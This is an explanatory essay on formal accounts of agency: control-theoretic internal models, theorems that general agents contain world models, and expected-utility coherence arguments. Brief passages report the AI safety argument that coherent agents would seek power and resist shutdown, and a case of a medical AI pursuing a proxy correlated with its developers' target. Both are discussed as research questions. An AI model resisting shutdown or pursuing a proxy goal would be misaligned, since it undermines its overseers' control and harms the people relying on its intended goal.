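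But the rule has to match the disturbance. If the temperature outside falls by 1° at every step, the heat the room needs rises by 0.1 at every step. The stored heat can rise that fast only if the error remains at 1°, so the room stays at 19°. To close the gap, the controller would also have to store a rate of change. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period. Sepulchre and colleagues consider an exact copy of such signals unrealistic, because it would have to be calibrated to a world that keeps varying.

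*Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of the internal model principle. To remove the error completely, even when the properties of the controlled system vary, a controller needs both feedback from the regulated variable and a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signals. Once the error is zero, the feedback contains no further information, so the controller's own dynamics must produce the output that keeps cancelling the disturbance. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) illustrates this with Mark Twain's apprenticeship on the Mississippi, where an experienced pilot taught him to steer by the remembered shape of the river instead of the shape he could see.

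Wonham extends the principle well beyond linear systems, but the extension relies on strong assumptions. One is that the controller runs independently of the outside world whenever regulation is perfect. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, observe that many control strategies violate this. For example, a controller that keeps a room within a temperature range despite random draughts has to respond to them even when the room is inside the range. When a reader of the forum post *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion, the post's author largely agreed, but added that Wonham and others take the assumptions to hold for real controllers that work properly.

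Thobani argues that even a rock can pass the principle's test. Suppose that high and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock then stays there, and the radioactive decay inside it serves as a clock. The rock's position and the clock together determine the height of the current wave, so an observer can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly. But the rock does nothing with this match. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that the system, or someone else, can use to succeed at a task.

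The integral controller comes closer, because its stored heat affects what it does. An engineer could use the figure of 2.5 to predict that the room would cool by 2.5° in the first step after the heater went off, but the controller never makes that prediction and has no part that works out what other amounts of heat would do. It has an internal model in the control engineer's sense, but it does not compare futures as Bach's definition requires.

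### Regulation as consistent belief

Virgo and colleagues ask when an observer can interpret the regulator's states as beliefs, rather than looking for a copy of the environment inside the regulator. Their theorem covers deterministic systems in discrete time and assumes little beyond successful regulation, so the system may observe its environment only partially.

Let x be the state of the system and y the state of its environment. The *good set* G contains the pairs (x, y) that the observer counts as success. For a thermostat, it might contain every pair in which the room is between 19° and 25°, and for an animal, every pair in which its body temperature is safe. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that is *forward-closed*, meaning that if the current pair is in R, the next pair will be too. The system is a good regulator if such a set exists, so it only has to succeed from starting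 points in R.

The observer can now attribute a belief to each state of the system:

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R

In state x, the system "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). These beliefs specify which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

The interpretation makes sense only if the system's beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If a reasoner knows that the environment is in one of several states, takes an action and then reads a sensor, they can list every state the action could have led to and cross out those that would have given a different reading. The belief map ψ is *consistent* if the system's next belief always includes every state left on the list. The next belief may also include other states, since a reasoner may forget.

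The observer attributes goals in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of all y such that (x, y) is in G. The system's goals are satisfied, according to its beliefs, if ψ(x) is a subset of φ(x) for every x and ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x. Without the second condition, a system that believed nothing was possible would pass.

The theorem states that the system regulates, with good set G and regulating set R, if and only if these beliefs are consistent and satisfied. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

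| Condition on the regulating set | Condition on the beliefs |
| --- | --- |
| From a pair in R, the next pair is always in R | The beliefs update consistently |
| R contains at least one pair | ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x |
| R lies inside G | ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x |

Only the match in the top row is nontrivial to check. If (x, y) is in R, then y is one of the states that the system in state x considers possible. The next pair, (x′, y′), is in R exactly when y′ belongs to ψ(x′), which means that the new belief includes what actually happened. If this holds for every pair in R, the beliefs are consistent.

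For example, an environment might flip between 0 and 1 at every step, with a device that has to match it. The device has no working sensor, but it also flips at every step. The good set is {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. The pair moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and back, so the good set is also a regulating set. This gives ψ(0) = {0} and ψ(1) = {1}, so the device in state x "believes" that y = x. The update is consistent, because anyone who knew that the environment was at 0 and would flip should next believe that it is at 1. A device that always stayed at 0 would match the environment only half the time. It would have no regulating set, so we couldn't use the theorem to attribute successful beliefs to it.

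If the flipping device starts at 0 while the environment is at 1, the two will never match. The device's beliefs will still update consistently, but they will always be false. A single outside disturbance can cause the same failure, because nothing in the device detects the mismatch. The device therefore tracks its environment without controlling anything by feedback.

The doorstop is simpler still. It has only one state, so its only belief is that the environment is somewhere in R. That belief never changes, even if R is a complicated set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, who searches for clues and talks to witnesses. With three suspects, the detective's belief might shrink from {A, B, C} to {A, C} and then to {C}, and each change would depend on what the detective had found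 out.

A thermostat falls between the two. Suppose it is 5° outside, the heater supplies 3 units when on, and the thermostat switches it on after a reading below 20° and off otherwise. The owner accepts anything from 18° to 22°. One regulating set pairs "on" with temperatures from 18.5° up to 20°, and "off" with temperatures from 20° up to 21.5°. From any temperature in the lower range, one step of heating takes the room into the upper range, and one step without heat takes it back. The thermostat's belief therefore changes with its state, but it has only two possible beliefs.

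The theorem doesn't show that the thermostat contains a world model. The thermostat's beliefs make sense only together with the room's equation, which the observer supplies. The thermostat itself doesn't contain the rate at which the room loses heat. Virgo and colleagues accept this and treat the model as part of an interpretation that the observer chooses.

### Vehicles and robots without maps

The best-known counterexamples to the slogan are very simple machines that perform well. In a book from the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, with each sensor wired to the motor on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle turns again,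 without using a map, a memory or a prediction of where it will be.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real robots on a related plan. Layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, connected the sensors to the motors without a central map of the surroundings. Brooks argued that the world can serve as its own best model, because a robot that needs to know something can use its sensors again.

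Virgo and colleagues also cite controllers that Randall Beer evolved in computer simulations. They reply that such systems can have models, though these may be more or less trivial. An observer can interpret a stronger signal from the vehicle's left sensor as a belief that the lamp is on the left. The claim that a good controller must have a model then remains formally true, but the interpretation adds almost nothing, since an observer can already predict from the wiring diagram which way the vehicle will turn, and the "belief" vanishes when the lamp goes out. The counterexamples do refute the practical advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model, and Virgo and colleagues reject that advice too.

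Machines of this kind are limited because they depend on their sensors to detect the relevant information when it is needed. Looking again would not help the corridor robot, for example, because three of its four squares look alike.

"Every good regulator is a model" therefore holds for every regulator only if the one unchanging belief attributed to a doorstop counts as a model. Stronger versions hold under particular conditions, such as when a controller has to cancel a changing disturbance completely, leaving no error to guide it, or has to store information before its task is specified. A good thermostat need not meet either condition, so Bach can require an agent to have a model of the future without counting every thermostat as an agent. The tree that grows its roots towards water is a harder case. Its success alone does not show that it predicts anything, and botanists would have to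 find out whether it stores information about where water will be or only responds to where water is now.

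## What success at many goals proves about a world model

A thermostat can do its one job without a model of the future. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system succeeds often enough at many goals in the same surroundings, each requiring a long series of steps, its choices contain the information needed to predict the effects of its actions. This holds regardless of the system's design or training. Such a "model" is more substantial than Conant and Ashby's, which could be a constant.

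### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, so it excludes the doorstop. Each action leads from the current state to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The corridor robot qualifies if we give it a sensor that reads the number of its square. For example, its move east from square 2 leads to square 3 with probability 0.9. For this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities.

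The simplest goals specify a state or an action, and whether it must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Several such goals can form a sequence, whose *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

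The agent is a policy that receives the goal as an input. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's chance. For example, if the best policy would get the machine fixed or reported 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an observer wants to work out the figure of 0.9 from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot can move west now and then succeed in *at most* 8 of its next 10 attempts to move east from square 2, or it can move east now and then succeed in *more than* 8.

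The first move only commits the robot to one of the alternatives. After that, it has to keep returning to square 2 and trying to move east, and it can't influence how many attempts succeed. The best first move is therefore the one that commits it to the likelier count. The observer then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 8:

| Number offered | Chance of at most that many successes | Chance of more | Best first move |
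| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.987 | East |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | East |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | East |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | West |

The best choice switches at 9, the median number of successes, so the observer estimates the probability as 9/10. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong number. With δ = 0.1, it can pick the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other, and no row of the table comes close to that. With δ = 0.5, it could still move east when the number is 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651. The observer's estimate would then be 1 instead of 0.9.

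More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (get back to the square, then get a particular result) and the first move takes one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound is loosest at P = 0.5, where it gives these maximum errors:

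| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 5,001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.032 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 5,001 sub-goals therefore reveals each probability to within about 0.03.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the maximum error at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, nearly seven times P, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard and still know almost nothing about how likely a rare accident is.

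Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's argument that robots can do without models. Even if designers don't build in a model, any agent that succeeds at enough long goals will have acquired the information a model would contain. So where transition probabilities are too hard to learn, no training method can guarantee success at long goals.

### A test in a random environment

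Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound guaranteed nothing about them.

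The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

Giving the same agent deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. For the least-trained agents, the average error was 0.155 at both depth 200 and depth 600. Presumably the procedure had by then recovered the agents' own mistaken estimates. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its subjective model, the procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong.

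All the agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning they estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned with those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an existing model from outside the agent. It doesn't test whether agents that learn by trial and error, without an explicit model, acquire a world model.

### Why the theorem exempts thermostats

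A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

Suppose the robot is on square 2, its goal is to reach the star in one step, and it moves east. The observer learns only that east is at least as good as west. The chances of reaching the star could be 0.9 for east and 0.1 for west, or 0.6 and 0.4. They could also be equal, at any value, because either move would then be optimal. The proof uses this last case. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever those effects are. The observer learns more from deeper goals because they include repeated attempts, so the agent has to choose between two counts, and the better choice depends on the size of the probability.

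An ordinary thermostat responds to the current difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting, and it has one goal for each setting. The theorem's myopic agent can do much more without knowing the transition probabilities, so a thermostat's success is no evidence that it contains a model of the room.

The theorem requires success at many goals, so looking further ahead is not enough either. The predictive controller that preheated the room before a cold spell did contain a model, but a timer set in advance could have produced the same temperatures on that occasion. A chess engine also has a single goal, to win. We don't need a theorem to know that it contains a model, because programmers wrote the rules of chess into it.

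### Random choices and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

If the agent randomises, the observer looks at which first move is more probable. This works only if δ is below ½, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to pick between the two counts gets at least half the best possible chance of success on every such goal without knowing anything. Below ½, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the bound is looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.013 at depth 5,001.

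The same bound holds when the agent sees its environment only partially, even if all the states look alike to it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made the required attempts, and it doesn't need to notice when it has achieved the goal. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, which requires judging which count is more likely.

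The result therefore covers fewer realistic cases than it might seem to. The original corridor robot, which can see only whether a star is there, would normally have a goal it can check, such as seeing the star. Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about its observations may not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

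Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be simpler. "At most 8 successes in 10" covers a great many different sequences of successes and failures. For agents that don't randomise, goals with just two sequences are enough, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n. (Imperfect agents again need a δ below ½.)

For example, the observer could let the robot choose between failing once and succeeding several times in a row. The chance of one failure is 0.1, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 0.109, and the chance of 22 is 0.098. An optimal robot therefore chooses the run when it is 21 successes or shorter, and the single failure when it is longer. From that switch alone, the observer can work out that the probability of success is between 0.897 and 0.901.

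### When the environment changes

So far the goals have varied while the environment has stayed the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a related result for agents that keep one goal while the environment changes. Each change is an intervention, which alters one mechanism from outside and leaves the others alone. A *causal model* predicts the effects of interventions because it specifies which variables influence which. For example, a model in which fire causes smoke predicts that turning on a smoke machine won't start a fire, even though smoke is a sign of fire.

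Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works for a patient, and the observer sets it to favour the first treatment with probability α. Suppose the agent believes that the first treatment cures 60% of the patients it suits, the second cures 90% of those it suits, and neither helps anyone else. The expected cure rates are 0.6α for the first treatment and 0.9(1 − α) for the second. These are equal at α = 0.6, so an agent that wants to cure people switches treatments there. The observer can infer from the switch that the agent considers the second treatment 1.5 times as effective as the first among the patients each suits.

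The full proof repeats this step with other interventions until the equations determine every probability that affects the agent's utility. If the agent has no regret, the observer recovers the causal model exactly. If its regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to the regret.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The observer must know the agent's utility function. The agent must know which intervention has taken place and respond well to a very large set of interventions that covers every relevant variable. Its decision must also leave the environment unchanged, so the theorem applies to diagnosing a patient but not to moving a robot. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this last condition. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

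Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some other treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and so has to know how that treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A thermostat fails this kind of test. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder still.

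Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals. Suppose two variables always change together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can plan for any goal without knowing which variable influences the other. But once someone intervenes on one of them, the agent needs to know the direction of influence.

### Having the information and using it

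All these theorems show that an observer could calculate a model from the agent's policy. They do not show that the agent plans with one, as Richens and colleagues state. For example, the corridor robot could store a table with the entry "east" for the numbers 0 to 8 and "west" for 9 and 10. An observer could work out the figure of 0.9 from the robot's choices. Whoever compiled the table needed to know something about this probability, but the robot only looks up entries and never predicts anything.

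Whether such a table counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term ambiguous and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. But Bach's definition requires an agent to compare predicted futures, and a system could satisfy the theorems without doing so.

According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical system could store a table with a separate answer for every long goal. A system that handles them all must calculate its answers from something more compact, and estimates of the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument for planning is plausible but separate from the theorems. To test it, researchers would have to find the part of the system that seems to be the model, change it,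 and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal both goal and model

In each of these proofs, the observer knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others. Planning produces a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method infers the model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy can't determine the goal or the model.

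The reason is that the expected utility of an action a, Σ P(o | a) u(o) summed over the outcomes o, stays the same if we swap two outcomes in both the agent's beliefs P and its utility function u. Suppose the robot on square 2 moves east. It may value the star at 1 and blank floor at 0, and correctly believe that east leads to the star with probability 0.9. Or it may value blank floor at 1 and the star at 0, and wrongly believe that east leads to blank floor with probability 0.9. In both cases, the expected utility is 0.9 for east and 0.1 for west, so the robot moves east.

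An observer can rule out the second explanation from the robot's choice only if they know that its goal is to reach the star. Without that knowledge, even seeing where the robot ends up isn't enough, because the robot might be failing at a different goal.

The observer also needs to know that the agent achieves the required success rate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent falls short of that rate, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would have achieved it. Someone who applied the recovery procedure without checking the agent's success might therefore recover the false model.

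Even a known goal and good performance may not be enough to predict behaviour in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on its usual patients. Treatment 0 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time. The AI is now to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data perfectly and disagree about the new patients:

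| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen the AI treat only its usual patients cannot tell which model it has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, in which the observer also sees how the agent responds to interventions.

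Prediction is even harder if the AI's goal is also uncertain, because the AI might have learned to pursue something that merely correlates with the health marker its developers measured. Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest advantage that the AI could attribute to treatment 1 over treatment 0 for the new patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. This lower bound is −0.4 if the observer knows that the AI's goal is the health marker. It falls to −0.64 if the observer knows only that the AI's own target is met at least 90% of the time when the marker is good. It is −1 if the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, so the observer can rule nothing out from the AI's past behaviour.

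## Agents as utility maximisers

The theorems about world models assume that an observer already knows the agent's goal. The utility account instead derives the goal, in the form of a utility function, from the agent's preferences. This works only if the preferences satisfy certain conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

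The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a plum and a 30% chance of an apple. An apple for certain also counts as a lottery. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four conditions, or axioms, that the preferences have to meet:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
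- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

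An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(o)u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

For example, suppose someone prefers a plum to a pear and a pear to an apple. We can give the plum a utility of 1 and the apple a utility of 0. To find the pear's utility, we offer the person a choice between a pear and a gamble that gives a plum with probability p and an apple otherwise. The axioms guarantee that the person is indifferent between the two at some value of p. If that value is 0.7, the pear's utility is 0.7.

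We can now predict choices we haven't seen. A lottery with equal chances of a pear and an apple has an expected utility of 0.35, so the person should prefer a 40% chance of a plum (with an apple otherwise). Independence justifies this step because it lets us replace the pear in the lottery with the gamble the person likes equally well.

Levine notes that the choices determine u only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures on different scales. The prediction account writes a utility function over observations as a goal distribution.

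The theorem shows only that the person chooses *as if* maximising expected utility. The figure of 0.7 is a summary we calculated from the person's choices. The person may never have thought of a number, so it would be a mistake to say that they chose a pear over an apple because the pear has a higher utility.

Human preferences often violate the axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem, cites the best-known case, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under the independence axiom, removing it should not change which option someone prefers,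 so no utility function fits both choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if a fair coin lands heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. This inference assumes that $10 is worth as much on a wet day as on a dry one. If the prize were an umbrella, the person might prefer the bet on rain even if they thought rain unlikely. Savage's method therefore separates beliefs from goals only by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the event that decides whether the agent wins it.

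### The coherence argument

Neither theorem shows that any actual agent meets the axioms. AI safety researchers have often argued that capable agents will meet them, because an agent that doesn't will waste what it values. Thornley sets out this *coherence argument* as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
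2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often care about the argument because they think such agents would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

The usual argument for the first premise is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum, and would pay $1 to swap any of these fruits for the one it prefers. Its preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. The agent has an apple and $10, and a trader offers it the three swaps in turn.

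| | Fruit | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Apple | $10 |
| After the first swap | Pear | $9 |
| After the second swap | Plum | $8 |
| After the third swap | Apple | $7 |

The agent has its apple back and has lost $3, although it wanted every trade. The trader can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of money. Levine suggests that competition may select against such preferences over time, since agents with them end up poorer.

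This simple pump works only on an agent that considers one trade at a time. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the offers. It can predict that if it bought the plum, it would then pay for the apple and end up with an apple and $7. It prefers a pear and $9, so it buys the pear and stops, and it has no reason to regret that trade. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight, and a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms.

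### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley rejects the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect the axioms to utility functions, but they don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies and expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

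The remaining arguments are money pumps, which require assumptions about how an agent chooses. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so a case that relies on money pumps alone also needs one that establishes completeness.

Completeness needs an argument, because an agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

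Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of the other two. It can take A now, or move on to a choice between A− and B. It might move on, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would end up with A− when it could have had A.

The agent can avoid this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, this rule excludes A−, so it takes B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it has lost nothing by its own standards. The rule also doesn't require it to act against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

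Thornley proves that this is true in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it turns down X to choose between Y and Z later. With foresight, it does this only if Y or Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X.

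Wentworth had suggested instead that the agent trade only for something strictly better. That also prevents the loss of a dollar, but it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, an egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap and never gets A+. An agent with enough foresight can avoid both problems by comparing complete sequences of trades and choosing one whose result is not worse than any other's.

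### Replies to Thornley

Gustafsson's argument for completeness uses the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, so an agent that has turned down A can rationally take A−, because A is no longer available. Thornley answers that the coherence argument needs a prediction about what advanced agents will do, and that such agents have good reason to remember what they turned down, because remembering protects them.

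Some readers of Thornley's post objected to its title, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherent preferences in some sense. That dispute is mostly about words. A more substantial objection was that it is reasonable to expect complete preferences, and one commenter asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without them. Another reader suggested three: a system for which working out preferences over all possible trades would take too much computation, one that imitates people whose preferences are incomplete, and one that does nothing whenever it detects an unfamiliar situation.

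A better reply accepts incomplete preferences and tries to save part of the conclusion. An agent that follows Thornley's rule and ends up with B acts just like a utility maximiser that values B more than A. When a series of choices is known in advance and the outcomes are certain, some utility function fits the choices of any agent that avoids dominated strategies. But the next series may require a different function. The agent might choose B over A+ on Monday and A− over B on Tuesday, and no single utility function fits both choices. An observer who inferred a utility function from Monday's choice would get Tuesday's wrong.

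The second premise also has problems. Exact Bayesian updating and comparing all possible futures require far more computation than any real agent has, which Levine considers a serious drawback of the classical picture. An agent may lose more by keeping a consistent set of values for everything than by making an occasional bad trade. A money pump also works only if someone knows the agent's preferences and offers it the right trades in the right order.

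Katja Grace accepts that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses may never arise. She defends a weaker version of the argument, in which coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour but do not guarantee it. This fits Levine's point that selection would remove an inconsistency only if it actually left the agent worse off.

### Why any behaviour maximises some utility

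The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might mean very little.

The theorem doesn't restrict what an outcome can be, so an outcome could be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does. For any policy, we can define a utility function u that is 1 for every history in which the agent always follows that policy and 0 for every other history. The policy is certain to get 1, the maximum. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that is highest for histories full of twitching. A doorstop maximises one that is highest for histories in which it lies still. A device that tosses a coin before each action maximises one that gives every history the same value.

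Even the fruit trader counts as coherent if it values histories in which it pays $3 to get its own apple back. If outcomes can be histories, no agent fails to maximise expected utility, so the first premise of the coherence argument is true but rules out no behaviour.

The usual reply is that a utility function counts only if it is simple and applies to outcomes that we can describe without listing the agent's actions. A chess engine's utility function can be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. This function takes one line to write and helps predict the engine's moves in new positions. A function that fits a long series of random actions has to list them all and doesn't help predict the next one. Under this rule, the fruit trader is incoherent again, because its three purchases don't count as an outcome.

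This reply is reasonable, but it implies that maximising expected utility is not what separates agents from other things. The chess engine differs from the random device because a short description of a goal predicts the engine's behaviour. Compression-based definitions of agency make this idea precise. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome or what counts as simple, so the observer has to decide both.

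The restriction also gives some odd results. It excludes people who want to climb a mountain and would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, because they care about how they get there. It includes a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the lowest point and so fits the very simple utility function "minus height". A rock on a hillside fits this function less well, because it will stay in a small hollow even when there is lower ground just over the edge.

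Even among simple utility functions, behaviour rarely identifies only one. A function that values all outcomes equally makes every policy optimal, so inverse reinforcement learning always has at least one useless answer to exclude. The right answer also depends on the agent's beliefs, as it did for the corridor robot. If a doctor diagnoses a disease she thinks is 50% likely, her decision makes sense as long as missing the disease would be at least as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks it is 20% likely, the same diagnosis makes sense only if missing the disease would be at least four times as bad.

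### What the account leaves out

The toy room shows how little a utility function may reveal about the system it describes. The simple controller supplied heat of 0.4(20 − T), where T is the room's temperature. Now imagine a utility maximiser that believes each unit of heat warms the room by one degree and that the room never loses heat. It wants the room to be close to 20° at the next step, but it also dislikes using heat. If h is the heat it supplies, its utility is

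u = −(20 − T − h)² − 1.5h²

The value of h that maximises u is 0.4(20 − T), which is exactly the controller's rule.

The controller has no beliefs about heat loss and no dislike of heating, but the utility account describes both systems the same way because they always supply the same heat. Like the theorems about world models, this account doesn't distinguish a system that plans from one that applies a fixed formula or looks up answers in a table. Savage's theorem has the same limitation, because the probabilities it derives need not exist inside the agent.

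The utility account also omits the correction of errors. When it is 5° outside, the controller falls 3° short of its setpoint, which is a failure on the control account. Under the utility description, the shortfall is not a failure, because supplying 1.2 units of heat is the best choice for an agent with those mistaken beliefs and that dislike of heating. The theorem does not require an agent to measure the result of an action and adjust the next one.

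A utility function describes more of the mechanism in a chess engine than in the room's controller. The engine's program contains values for a win, a draw and a loss, and a search that uses them. If a programmer raises the value of a draw, the engine will accept draws more readily. No part of the room's controller corresponds to a dislike of heat, so nobody could change that dislike separately from the response to cold.

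Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. Developers write a numerical reward into the training process, but Levine warns that the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal. An observer who wants to know the agent's goal still has to examine the agent.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Developers don't normally write a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to test whether one fits the model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position.

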